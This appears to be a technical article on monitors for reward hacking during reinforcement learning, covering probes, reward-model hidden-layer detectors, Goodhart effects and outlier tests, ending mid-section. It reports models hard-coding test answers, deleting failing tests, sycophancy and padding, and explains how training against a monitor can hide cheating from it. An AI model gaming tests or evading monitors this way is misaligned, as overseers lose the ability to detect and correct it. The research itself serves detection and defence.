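# Monitors That Share Internals with the Reward Signal

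## What a monitor is and what it can share with the reward

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of its task. A monitor, or detector, scores a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activations for this behaviour. Developers often build the monitor from the network they are training, or from the network that supplies the reward, since either one already computes much of what a monitor needs. A monitor built this way may become less accurate during training, because training changes the model and favours whatever the reward overrates.

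In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave programming contest problems to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. The model writes a program, receives the results of some visible tests and may revise its work, with at most three turns in total. Each problem has twelve more tests that are hidden from the model. During training, the reward is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. A program can get a reward of 1 by solving the problem or by recognizing the example inputs and printing the expected answers, which programmers call hard-coding. Where the model may edit the test file, it can also delete the test that its program fails. Under this reward alone, shortcuts made up 82 to 91% of the passing solutions on problems outside the training set.

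The prompts the team used to collect its examples told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, and the version with locked tests named hard-coding as acceptable. Without that permission, shortcuts on the locked tests fell from about 22% of attempts to 0.9%. When the model could edit the tests, the wording made little difference. The model took a shortcut in 16.3% of attempts before the team deleted the phrase and in 19.5% after.

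A probe is a small classifier that runs alongside the model and reads a concept from its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. One version takes the activations at two of the model's 36 layers, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score for cheating, and averages the eight highest scores. Since the model computes those activations anyway, the probe adds only about three milliseconds. The team fitted it on labelled attempts by the untrained model. Whether it stays accurate on the trained model depends on what it shares with the things that training changes and rewards.

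### How a training step works

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For a prompt x, it assigns each possible output y a probability π(y|x). In a reinforcement learning step, the policy samples several outputs, a reward scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. Jiang and colleagues use eight attempts at one problem per step. If five of the eight pass, three of them by hard-coding, the update reinforces all five because the reward doesn't depend on how a program passes.

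A test runner can score code. No such test exists for a request to explain a contract, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score outputs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model and attach a small linear layer, the head, which turns the network's final hidden state into one number r. The training data are pairs of answers of which people preferred one. The model's probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

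P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Training adjusts the weights until the preferred answers tend to lead. Apart from its head, then, a reward model is an ordinary language model, with hidden layers to which anyone can attach a second classifier.

Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for the KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from its starting point π_ref. The policy then maximizes

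average of r(x, y) − β · KL, where KL = average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x),

with both averages over the policy's own outputs. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start adds log 10, about 2.3, to the average in the KL term. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one lets the reward dominate. The penalty applies to outputs only, so activations can in principle shift a good deal while it stays small. It is also going out of fashion in some quarters: according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, among them those of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop it altogether.

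Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, define reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the training environment to get high reward without fulfilling the human intent behind it. Because intent is hard to measure, some researchers use toy tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues use a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file holds the puzzle and another checks the answer, and the model may rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 when the checking file reports success, and the true reward is 1 when the expression solves the original puzzle. A hack is defined as an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

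The true reward in this set-up is a held-out check, meaning a test of behaviour that is never used in training. Most of what researchers know about monitors under training comes from such checks, but they can also miss things. Among the attempts Jiang and colleagues collected with locked tests, 150 took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests, so the team also had a separate language model judge the final files.

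### Three monitors and their ties to the reward

Shared internals are the weights, representations, pretraining, or training data that a monitor has in common with the reward model or the policy. How much is shared varies widely between kinds of monitor.

A classifier on the reward model's hidden layers shares the most with the reward. The same weights turn a prompt and an answer into hidden states, from which the head computes a reward and the classifier computes, for example, a probability of hacking. If an honest answer and a sham one produce the same final hidden state, the head must give them the same reward, and a classifier on that state must give them the same probability, however well it was trained. A classifier on an earlier layer may avoid this failure if that layer still separates the two answers.

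A probe on the policy reads the model being trained, so every update to the policy's weights changes the activations the probe receives, even if the probe itself stays fixed. It therefore matters whether a researcher later tests the original probe, which was fitted before training and left unchanged, or a refitted probe, which is fitted to the trained model's activations with fresh labels. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the network processing the text can be the policy itself, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, or a separate model. A probe on a frozen copy still reads the policy's original representations, but the policy can change the score only by writing different text.

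Whether such a probe shares anything with the reward depends on what supplies the reward. A test runner has no neural network whose internals the probe could share. If the reward comes from a reward model, and developers built that model and the policy from the same pretrained language model, the two start with the same representations, including the same blind spots. Fine-tuning then makes their weights differ to some degree.

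The third kind of monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before their answer. It is typically another language model with a prompt that describes the behaviour to look for. It may share no weights with the policy or the reward model, though a monitor from the same model family will share much of their pretraining. Its inputs can also tie it to the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two monitors that both receive the task, the reasoning, the final answer and the position in training. One also receives the reward score, so an inflated reward can mislead it directly, even if it shares no weights with the reward model. A monitor with none of these ties still depends on text that the policy wrote.

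A monitor and a reward model can also share training data, which is a less visible link. In the standard recipe, described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people compare answers written by the same fine-tuned model that the policy starts from. The reward model is therefore trained on the kind of text the policy writes at the start, and on little or none of the kind it writes later. A monitor trained on the same comparisons has the same gap, even if it runs on an unrelated network.

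Sharing matters because it can make errors coincide: the outputs that the reward overrates may then be the ones that the monitor passes.

### How training pressure reaches a monitor

Optimization pressure is the tendency of training or selection to favor whatever scores higher. It can affect a monitor even when no one intends it to. In the simplest arrangement, only the task reward drives training, and the monitor's scores are just logged. Training still changes the policy's outputs and activations, and it favors outputs that the reward wrongly scores highly. A monitor that makes the same errors as the reward can therefore fail even though its scores never influenced an update.

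Developers may instead put the score into the reward. Jiang and colleagues train on R − λψ, where R is 1 for a visible pass, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0.5, a hard-coded program that passes and receives the full score of 1 for cheating still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns at most 0, so cheating is rewarded more than honest failure even when the probe detects it. At λ = 2, the same program earns −1. Wong and colleagues first turn the score into a yes or no, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of good validation examples, and then either subtract reward from flagged outputs or drop them from the update.

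A further option is to let gradients flow through the score. A gradient tells the training algorithm which way to move each weight in order to lower some cost. Write c for the monitor's cost on an output y. For a probe on the current policy, c depends on the weights in two ways, and the gradient that Fel and colleagues derive has, for a single output, two terms:

gradient of average c = average of [c · ∇log π(y|x)] + average of [∇c].

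The left-hand term changes which outputs the policy samples, making heavily penalized ones rarer. The right-hand term changes the penalty on an unchanged output by moving the activations that the probe reads. If developers detach the score, treating it as a plain number, only the left-hand term remains, and the monitor acts like any other reward. If they leave it attached, the optimizer can directly lower the score of a hard-coded program without changing the program's text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses an attached score. Its loss for each token is max(0, 1 + z), where a positive probe score z indicates the unwanted property, so the loss stops pushing z down once it reaches −1. Detaching the score does not guarantee stability because, as Fel and colleagues note, the activations of a policy under training still change from one update to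 the next.

A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the fewest alarms also puts pressure on the monitor, even though this choice involves no gradient or reward. Milder forms of such selection are routine. For example, the same study of probe training picks the saved version of each model that a judge model rates least harmful, among versions that keep at least 95% of the model's original usefulness.

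Selecting models with a test undermines the test less than training against it does, as an example in Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer tests each model after training, discards it if it fails and starts again with another idea. Aligned models that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all attempts, and misaligned models that pass make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, and the test is easy to circumvent, MacDermott expects that chance to stay near 10%, since training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

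The calculation assumes that each attempt is drawn independently from the list. Developers normally use earlier results to choose what to try next, and MacDermott acknowledges that this can overfit to a test, though in practice much less than training on it does. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that the two uses can be cleanly separated, because ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment. It argues that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

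### When a monitor stays informative

A monitor stays informative if it remains accurate on the trained policy's own outputs. A low alarm rate doesn't show this, because alarms may stop either when the policy stops cheating or when cheating no longer raises the monitor's score. To tell these cases apart, researchers must collect new outputs from the trained policy, label them with a held-out check, and compare the labels with the monitor's scores. Accuracy before training is a poor substitute for this test, as Wong and colleagues found when they used monitors as penalties.

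The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if four hacked outputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, there are 20 pairs of one hacked and one honest output. The hacked output scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

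A working alarm also needs a threshold. At 0.5, this monitor flags three of the four hacked outputs and one of the five honest ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. A developer who can tolerate no false alarms must raise the threshold above 0.7, where the monitor catches only half of the hacks.

If training halves every score, no output reaches 0.5 any more and the alarms stop, but the AUROC is still 0.85, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the old performance exactly. If instead the honest scores stay the same and the hacked outputs' scores fall to 0.3, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02, the old threshold produces one alarm instead of four, and that alarm is false. The AUROC is then 6/20, or 0.3, which is worse than guessing, even though the drop in alarms looks like progress.

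Researchers often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, since most outputs in real use are innocent and false alarms add up. This figure can distinguish monitors with similar AUROCs. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, monitors with AUROCs between 0.990 and 0.997 caught 91 to 99% of shortcuts at that setting. Estimating it reliably also takes many honest examples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, sets each threshold using only 40 to 47 harmless cases. A 1% limit then means a threshold above the highest-scoring harmless case, so a single unusual case can move it.

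Some programming problems invite cheating more than others, so a monitor could score well overall just by recognizing the problem. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem and average the results across problems. Monitors also become harder to test when cheating is rare, as it should be if training goes well, because few bad cases remain. Jiang and colleagues found only 37 shortcuts among 4,000 attempts under their milder prompt, so they don't treat their figures as a precise estimate of accuracy.

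## Why training erodes a monitor whose errors match the reward's

The damage from coinciding errors can be worked out in a small statistical model. Give every output a true quality V, and let the reward measure that quality with an error E:

R = V + E.

The monitor reads the same output with an error F of its own:

M = V + F.

Here M is high for outputs that look good, so a monitor that scores bad behavior is M with the sign reversed. Across the outputs the policy writes before training, V, E and F each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is independent of both errors. The only number left to choose is c, the correlation between E and F. At c = 0 the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the reward's, and at c = 1 the monitor is a copy of the reward. Shared internals would tend to raise c.

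Before training, the monitor's correlation with quality is 1/√2 (about 0.71) for every value of c, so a developer who tests monitors on ordinary outputs can't tell a good choice of c from a bad one.

Training favors outputs with a high R. Take those with R = 4, which is far out: only about one output in 430 scores that high or higher at the start. When two normal variables have mean 0, the average of one at a given value of the other is that value times their covariance, divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of V and R is 1 and the variance of R is 2, so

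average of V at R = r is r/2.

The covariance of M and R is 1 from the shared V plus c from the two errors, so

average of M at R = r is (1 + c)r/2.

So at r = 4, average quality is 2 and the other 2 points of reward are error. A monitor with c = 0 correctly reads 2, while one with c = 0.9 reads 3.8, nearly double the true value.

A natural alarm is the gap between the two scores, R − M. Quality cancels out of it and leaves E − F, whose covariance with E is 1 − c and whose variance is 2(1 − c). Its correlation with the reward's error is therefore

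(1 − c) / √(2(1 − c)) = √((1 − c)/2),

which is 0.71 at c = 0 and 0.22 at c = 0.9. At c = 1 the alarm is always zero.

| Error correlation c | Average M at R = 4 (true quality: 2) | Average alarm at R = 4 | Alarm's correlation with reward error, before training | M's correlation with quality among outputs at R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
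| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | none | none |

The same algebra gives the last column, which equals √((1 − c)/(3 + c)). All four monitors looked equally good before training. But among outputs with equal reward, the poor ones are exactly those with a large E, and a monitor that shares the error overrates them.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same averages as picking outputs at R = 4. The policy that maximizes average R − β · KL multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β). For normal variables, this moves the average of V by 1/β, of R by 2/β and of M by (1 + c)/β. With β = 0.5, the averages are again 4 for the reward, 2 for quality, and 2 or 3.8 for the monitor, at a KL of 4. A smaller β moves every average further in the same proportions, so half of the gain in reward is error at any β.

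### Putting the monitor into the reward

Suppose the developer now subtracts half of the alarm from the reward. Since R − ½(R − M) = (R + M)/2, training then favors outputs with a high R + M. Let c = 0, the best case. The sum R + M equals 2V + E + F and has variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Its covariance is 2 with V and 3 with M. At R + M = 6,

average of V = 6 × 2/6 = 2, and average of M = 6 × 3/6 = 3.

Quality is still 2, but the monitor, which used to read 2, now reads 3. The reward also reads 3, so the average alarm has dropped from 2 to 0 while both scores are one point too high. Training selected for F just as it selected for E, even though the two were independent.

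The monitor also can no longer rank outputs by quality. Among outputs with R + M = 6, the correlation between M and quality is zero. R and M are equally reliable here, so their sum contains all the information they provide about V, and how the sum splits between them is noise. If the sum weighted R and M unequally, M would keep some information. A third monitor with independent errors, kept out of training, would still average 2 on these outputs, and its scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with quality.

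Using the monitor can still be worthwhile. At the same KL of 4, training on R alone brings average quality to 2, while training on R + M brings it to 2.31 with c = 0 and 2.03 with c = 0.9. Both monitors become less accurate, but the independent one improves quality, while the one that shares the reward's errors barely does. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, simulated monitors with random errors likewise worked better as penalties than more accurate real ones.

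### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization scaling laws

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

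In the worked example, the reward's correlation with quality is 0.71 over all outputs but only 0.27 among those with R above 4. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that when the goal and error are normally distributed, the correlation between reward and goal among outputs above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, even if goal and error are themselves correlated. The paper calls the effect benign when the true goal keeps rising, as V does here. The effect is benign for the policy but less so for the monitor, because a developer who relies on M still gets a wrong reading from a policy that has improved.

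Real policies can do worse than that. The standard measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

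The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, two formulas described the gold score:

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·log d).

Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and halving b doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. The team chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores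 was nearly identical.

Adding a KL penalty to the reward let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, much as β only sets the distance in the normal model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

They also derive a more general form of the r/2 rule, in which the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. Under that rule the gold score never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation. The first is "regressional" Goodhart, as when basketball players selected by height alone disappoint because height is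 only part of skill. The second is "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization leaves the range where the proxy and the goal were related.

Fresh data helps only with the second effect. The team estimates that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model k times during training adds b·d·log k to the gold score but does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that such retraining slows overoptimization, but by less each round.

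One weakness of the design is that the gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 networks. The team notes that the results might not carry over to human judgment if the reward models are substantially correlated. A gold model that shares errors with the proxy is in the same position as M with c above 0, so it would hide part of the decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. So removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

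The 2022 experiments left the role of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log D, K),

where D is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed KL. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The square root of log D fitted the best gold scores closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. Growth this slow is sobering. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling in the bare formula by only about 40%. It also follows that the KL budget should grow with log D, because any further movement is optimization that the data can't support. The experiments reweighted or selected samples from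 a fixed policy and didn't train one.

### Heavy-tailed and uneven errors

Normally distributed errors are a mild case because extreme values are so rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chance that one exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and a KL penalty can fail completely.

Suppose the reward's error under the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The starting policy then produces outputs with an error above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy, raises the average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the starting policy. If it instead produces outputs with an error above a million once in 100,000 attempts, it still gains at least 10, and the KL is about 0.0003. With standard normal errors, raising the average error by 10 requires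 a KL of at least 50. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that, under heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at a KL close to zero and are no better than the starting policy.

If the monitor's errors were independent, the gap between R and M would be enormous on such outputs. But the monitor would have to run on one of those outputs to reveal the gap, and a spot check of a few thousand outputs would probably miss a case that occurs once in 100,000.

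Other penalties can close this gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large changes in probability. One member is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π_ref over the policy's own outputs. It is about 11.5 and 18.4 in the two cases above, so it penalizes the rarer outputs more, whereas KL penalizes them less. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that a closely related penalty, the chi-squared divergence, often led to higher true reward than KL in its test environments.

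Reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also prove that light-tailed error is harmless in the long run if it is independent of quality. Gold scores still fell in 2022, which they explain by suggesting that the errors were probably not independent of quality.

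Dependence of a simple kind is enough to do harm. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze best-of-n selection and find that normal errors allow steady improvement when they are equally large everywhere. If the errors are largest for poor outputs, selection can end up worse than a random pick, because the very highest scores come from wherever the errors spread widest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same thing as a race between right and wrong answers. Let right answers score higher on average by a margin m, and let the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation that is larger by s. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

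n = e^(m²/2s²).

When m = 1, that is about 7 samples for s = 0.5 and about 3,000 for s = 0.25. A developer who tests with small samples could easily see only the improving part of the curve.

On real data this looks uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, and in six of the 65 pairs, all in code generation, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. For one of these models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. A reward model's average accuracy can miss such a defect because, when the best of 64 answers is chosen, half of the selected answers come from roughly the top 1% of scores. A monitor's AUROC on ordinary outputs has the same limitation.

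### What the normal model leaves out

All of these calculations select or reweight outputs that the starting policy could already write, and they treat c as a constant. A trained policy can produce outputs unlike any in the original distribution, where no one has measured c. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better may learn that longer is better without limit. A monitor trained on the same comparisons may learn the same rule. Its errors would then match the reward's most closely on very long answers, where the reward is wrong, even if c was low at the start. The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, as restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward only under the starting policy, so the correlation can weaken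 during training. It counts an optimized policy as hacking if its true reward is lower than the starting policy's. By this standard nothing in the normal model is hacking, since quality rises from 0 to 2.

The model also assumes that each output has one fixed M. A probe on the policy breaks this assumption because training can change the activations it reads while the text, and therefore V and R, stays the same. If gradients flow through the probe's score, the covariances no longer limit the gap between M and quality, even if c starts at 0.

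## Detectors built on the reward model's hidden layers

A reward model's hidden layers contain far more information than its score. In a model of about eight billion parameters, the final hidden state h is typically a list of 4,096 numbers, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, r = w · h. Responses whose hidden states differ only in directions orthogonal to w get the same reward. In two dimensions with w = (1, 1), for example, an honest response at (2, 1) and a sham one at (0, 3) both score 3. A classifier that subtracts the second number from the first gives 1 for the honest response and −3 for the sham one. With 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions orthogonal to w, and any of them might separate honest responses from sham ones.

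A detector that uses only the reward score has no general way to tell an attacked model from a clean one. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves that for any distribution of observed rewards, some clean model and some attacked model both produce it, even though the attacked model's reward without the inflation is lower by any chosen amount.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, looked for the hidden signal in policies with one of three behaviors: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers to make them longer, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. Among responses with a reward above 0.85, genuine and exploitative ones had nearly the same scores. The two groups separated when the researchers plotted how closely each response's hidden state aligned with the direction from a rejected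 answer to a preferred one. However, the groups are very uneven in size, and the programming plot contains 303 exploits and two genuine responses. A classifier that used only this direction reached an average AUROC of just 0.64, so a single well-chosen direction isn't enough to detect the signal reliably.

### InfoRM and the search for outliers

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, changed the reward model itself. Their version squeezes the hidden state into a short code, usually of 128 numbers, before it computes the reward. This narrow layer is an information bottleneck: it should keep what predicts people's preferences and drop the rest. With X for the text, S for the code and Y for people's choice between two answers, training maximizes

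I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another. The left-hand term rewards a code that predicts the choice, and the right-hand term penalizes any other information the code contains about the text.

Neither term is easy to compute, so the team maximizes a lower bound. For each text, the network outputs a mean m and a spread σ for every number in the code, then draws the number as m + σε, where ε is random noise. A small network turns the code into a reward. For one pair of answers, the objective is

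log P(preferred answer wins) − β · (KL for the preferred answer + KL for the rejected one).

This KL measures how far an answer's code is from pure noise, and it doesn't involve the policy. Each number in the code contributes ½(m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A number with m = 0 and σ = 1 contributes zero and carries no information about the text. Suppose the model uses one number to separate the two answers, with m = 2 for one, m = −2 for the other and σ = 0.5 for both. That number then contributes 2.3 for each answer. At β = 0.1, the setting that worked best, this adds 0.46 to the pair's loss. Raising the model's probability for the preferred answer from 50% to about 80% would lower the loss by about the same amount, so encoding a feature that helps much less would raise the total loss.

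After reinforcement learning, the policy's worst responses had codes far from those of responses from the starting policy. Miao and colleagues first measured this with a Cluster Separation Index. It groups the trained policy's codes into clusters, multiplies each cluster's size by the distance from its center to the nearest response from the starting policy, and adds up the results. In a run on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

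A year later, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. They collect responses from the policy before reinforcement learning and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their codes. For a new response with code s, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

D² measures how far s is from the center relative to the usual spread, accounting for correlations between the numbers. If the original codes follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which gives the probability p that an ordinary response would lie at least this far out. A response with p below 0.01 counts as an outlier, and the share of responses that are outliers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

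Take a code of two numbers, the first for length and the second for detail. (Real codes come with no such labels.) Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because longer answers usually contain more detail. Then

D² = (s₁² − 1.6·s₁s₂ + s₂²) / 0.36, and p = e^(−D²/2).

The cutoff is D² = 9.2. A long, detailed answer at (2, 2) has D² = 4.4 and p = 0.11, so it passes. A long answer with little detail, at (1.5, −1), has D² = 15.7 and p = 0.0004. It is closer to the center in ordinary distance, at 1.8 against 2.8, but the test flags it because the starting policy almost never writes such answers. If 30 out of 200 responses exceed the cutoff, the MOP is 15%, compared with about 1% for the starting policy. In practice, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary distance, which ignores the covariance.

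Real codes aren't exactly normal. To bring them closer to normal, Miao and colleagues discard the starting policy's most extreme responses before fitting the distribution. This makes Σ too small, so the real false alarm rate could be higher than 1%. The MOP is therefore probably safer to read as a trend than as a literal percentage.

They also give a reason why distance should matter. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · h, and that the comparisons between answers put the true weights somewhere in an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂. The lowest reward consistent with the data is then

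θ̂ · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root on the right is the Mahalanobis distance from the origin. In other words, the distance limits how wrong the reward can be. If the answers that people compared hardly varied in some direction, the data say little about its weight, and a policy that moves that way gets a reward nobody has checked. The derivation assumes that the compared answers came from the starting policy and that the features average zero. It covers errors from too little data but not errors in the labels, which can put the whole ellipsoid in the wrong place.

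### How well the outlier test works

The 2025 experiments used four open-weight language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and prompts from 15 datasets. The reward models learned from Anthropic's published comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or went off topic. For every model and dataset, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones. With an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the policy's GPT-4-judged win rate against its starting point fell late in training. Using the MOP to decide when to stop training gave a better policy than adding a KL penalty.

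Miao and colleagues present these results as plots, without an AUROC or a true positive rate, so the test is hard to compare with other monitors.

In these runs, an ordinary reward model set the reward, and InfoRM was used only for monitoring. The two models started from the same network and were trained on the same preference data, but their final weights differed. When InfoRM supplied the reward itself, the MOP stayed low throughout, partly because the policy behaved better. GPT-4 found fewer hacked responses, and the win rate on helpfulness prompts no longer fell. On harmlessness prompts, the win rate still slipped late in training and the codes drifted slightly from their starting distribution, so the test remained somewhat sensitive to failures of InfoRM's own reward, at least in that case.

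The outlier test is unreliable on ordinary reward models. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary model's hidden layer are not always hacks, and the 2025 experiments confirmed this. They attribute it to the layer being more spread out and more complex than InfoRM's. A developer who wants to use the test must therefore train an InfoRM model, even if another model sets the reward.

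Hidden layers are useful because they hold information that the score leaves out, but the bottleneck makes outliers meaningful by throwing much of it away. If a hack differs from an honest answer only in something the bottleneck discards, the two get the same code.

An outlier is a response that the starting policy would rarely have written, so a test for outliers can miss bad responses and flag good ones. In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was sycophantic 34% of the time before reinforcement learning and 68% after it. If the new sycophantic answers resemble the old ones, they could all fall well inside the original distribution. A policy that learns a new skill will start to write answers it couldn't write before, and the test may flag them. Normal responses stayed close to their starting distribution in the 2025 experiments, but those policies made only one pass through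 the training prompts.

### When training penalizes the same distance

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty. The policy then maximizes the average of

r(x) − γ · D(x),

and γ = 0.1 worked best. This improved the policies. On harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the one without it in 16%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 also labeled fewer responses as hacked.

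The evidence that hacking fell in these runs comes from GPT-4's judgments, which played no part in the reward. The MOP also stayed low, and the team counts this as further evidence that the penalty prevents hacking. But training had just pushed D down, so a low MOP can't show that the hacking stopped.

Miao and colleagues don't report how well D still separates hacked from normal responses in these runs, so what follows is inference. In 128 dimensions, a typical response of the starting policy has a D of about 11.3, and the cutoff for p = 0.01 is about 13.0. At γ = 0.1, moving from the typical value to the cutoff lowers the reward by 0.17. A hack that makes this move and gains more than 0.17 would still raise the net reward, and it would still show up as an outlier. A high MOP in a penalized run is therefore still a warning, but a low MOP is much weaker evidence of normal behavior than it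 would be without the penalty, because the hacks that survive the penalty are disproportionately the ones that D fails to detect.

The team used the MOP to choose β and γ, because the MOP rose late in training when either was below 0.1. Choosing settings this way also selects for a low MOP, though more weakly. However, GPT-4 win rates peaked at the same values.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues train a classifier on examples of hacks instead of looking for outliers. Their Auditor is a network of 25 to 50 million parameters that reads the layer just before the reward model's head. It outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuine. For examples of genuine responses, the team uses preferred answers from the preference data and checks them against a separate measure for each task.

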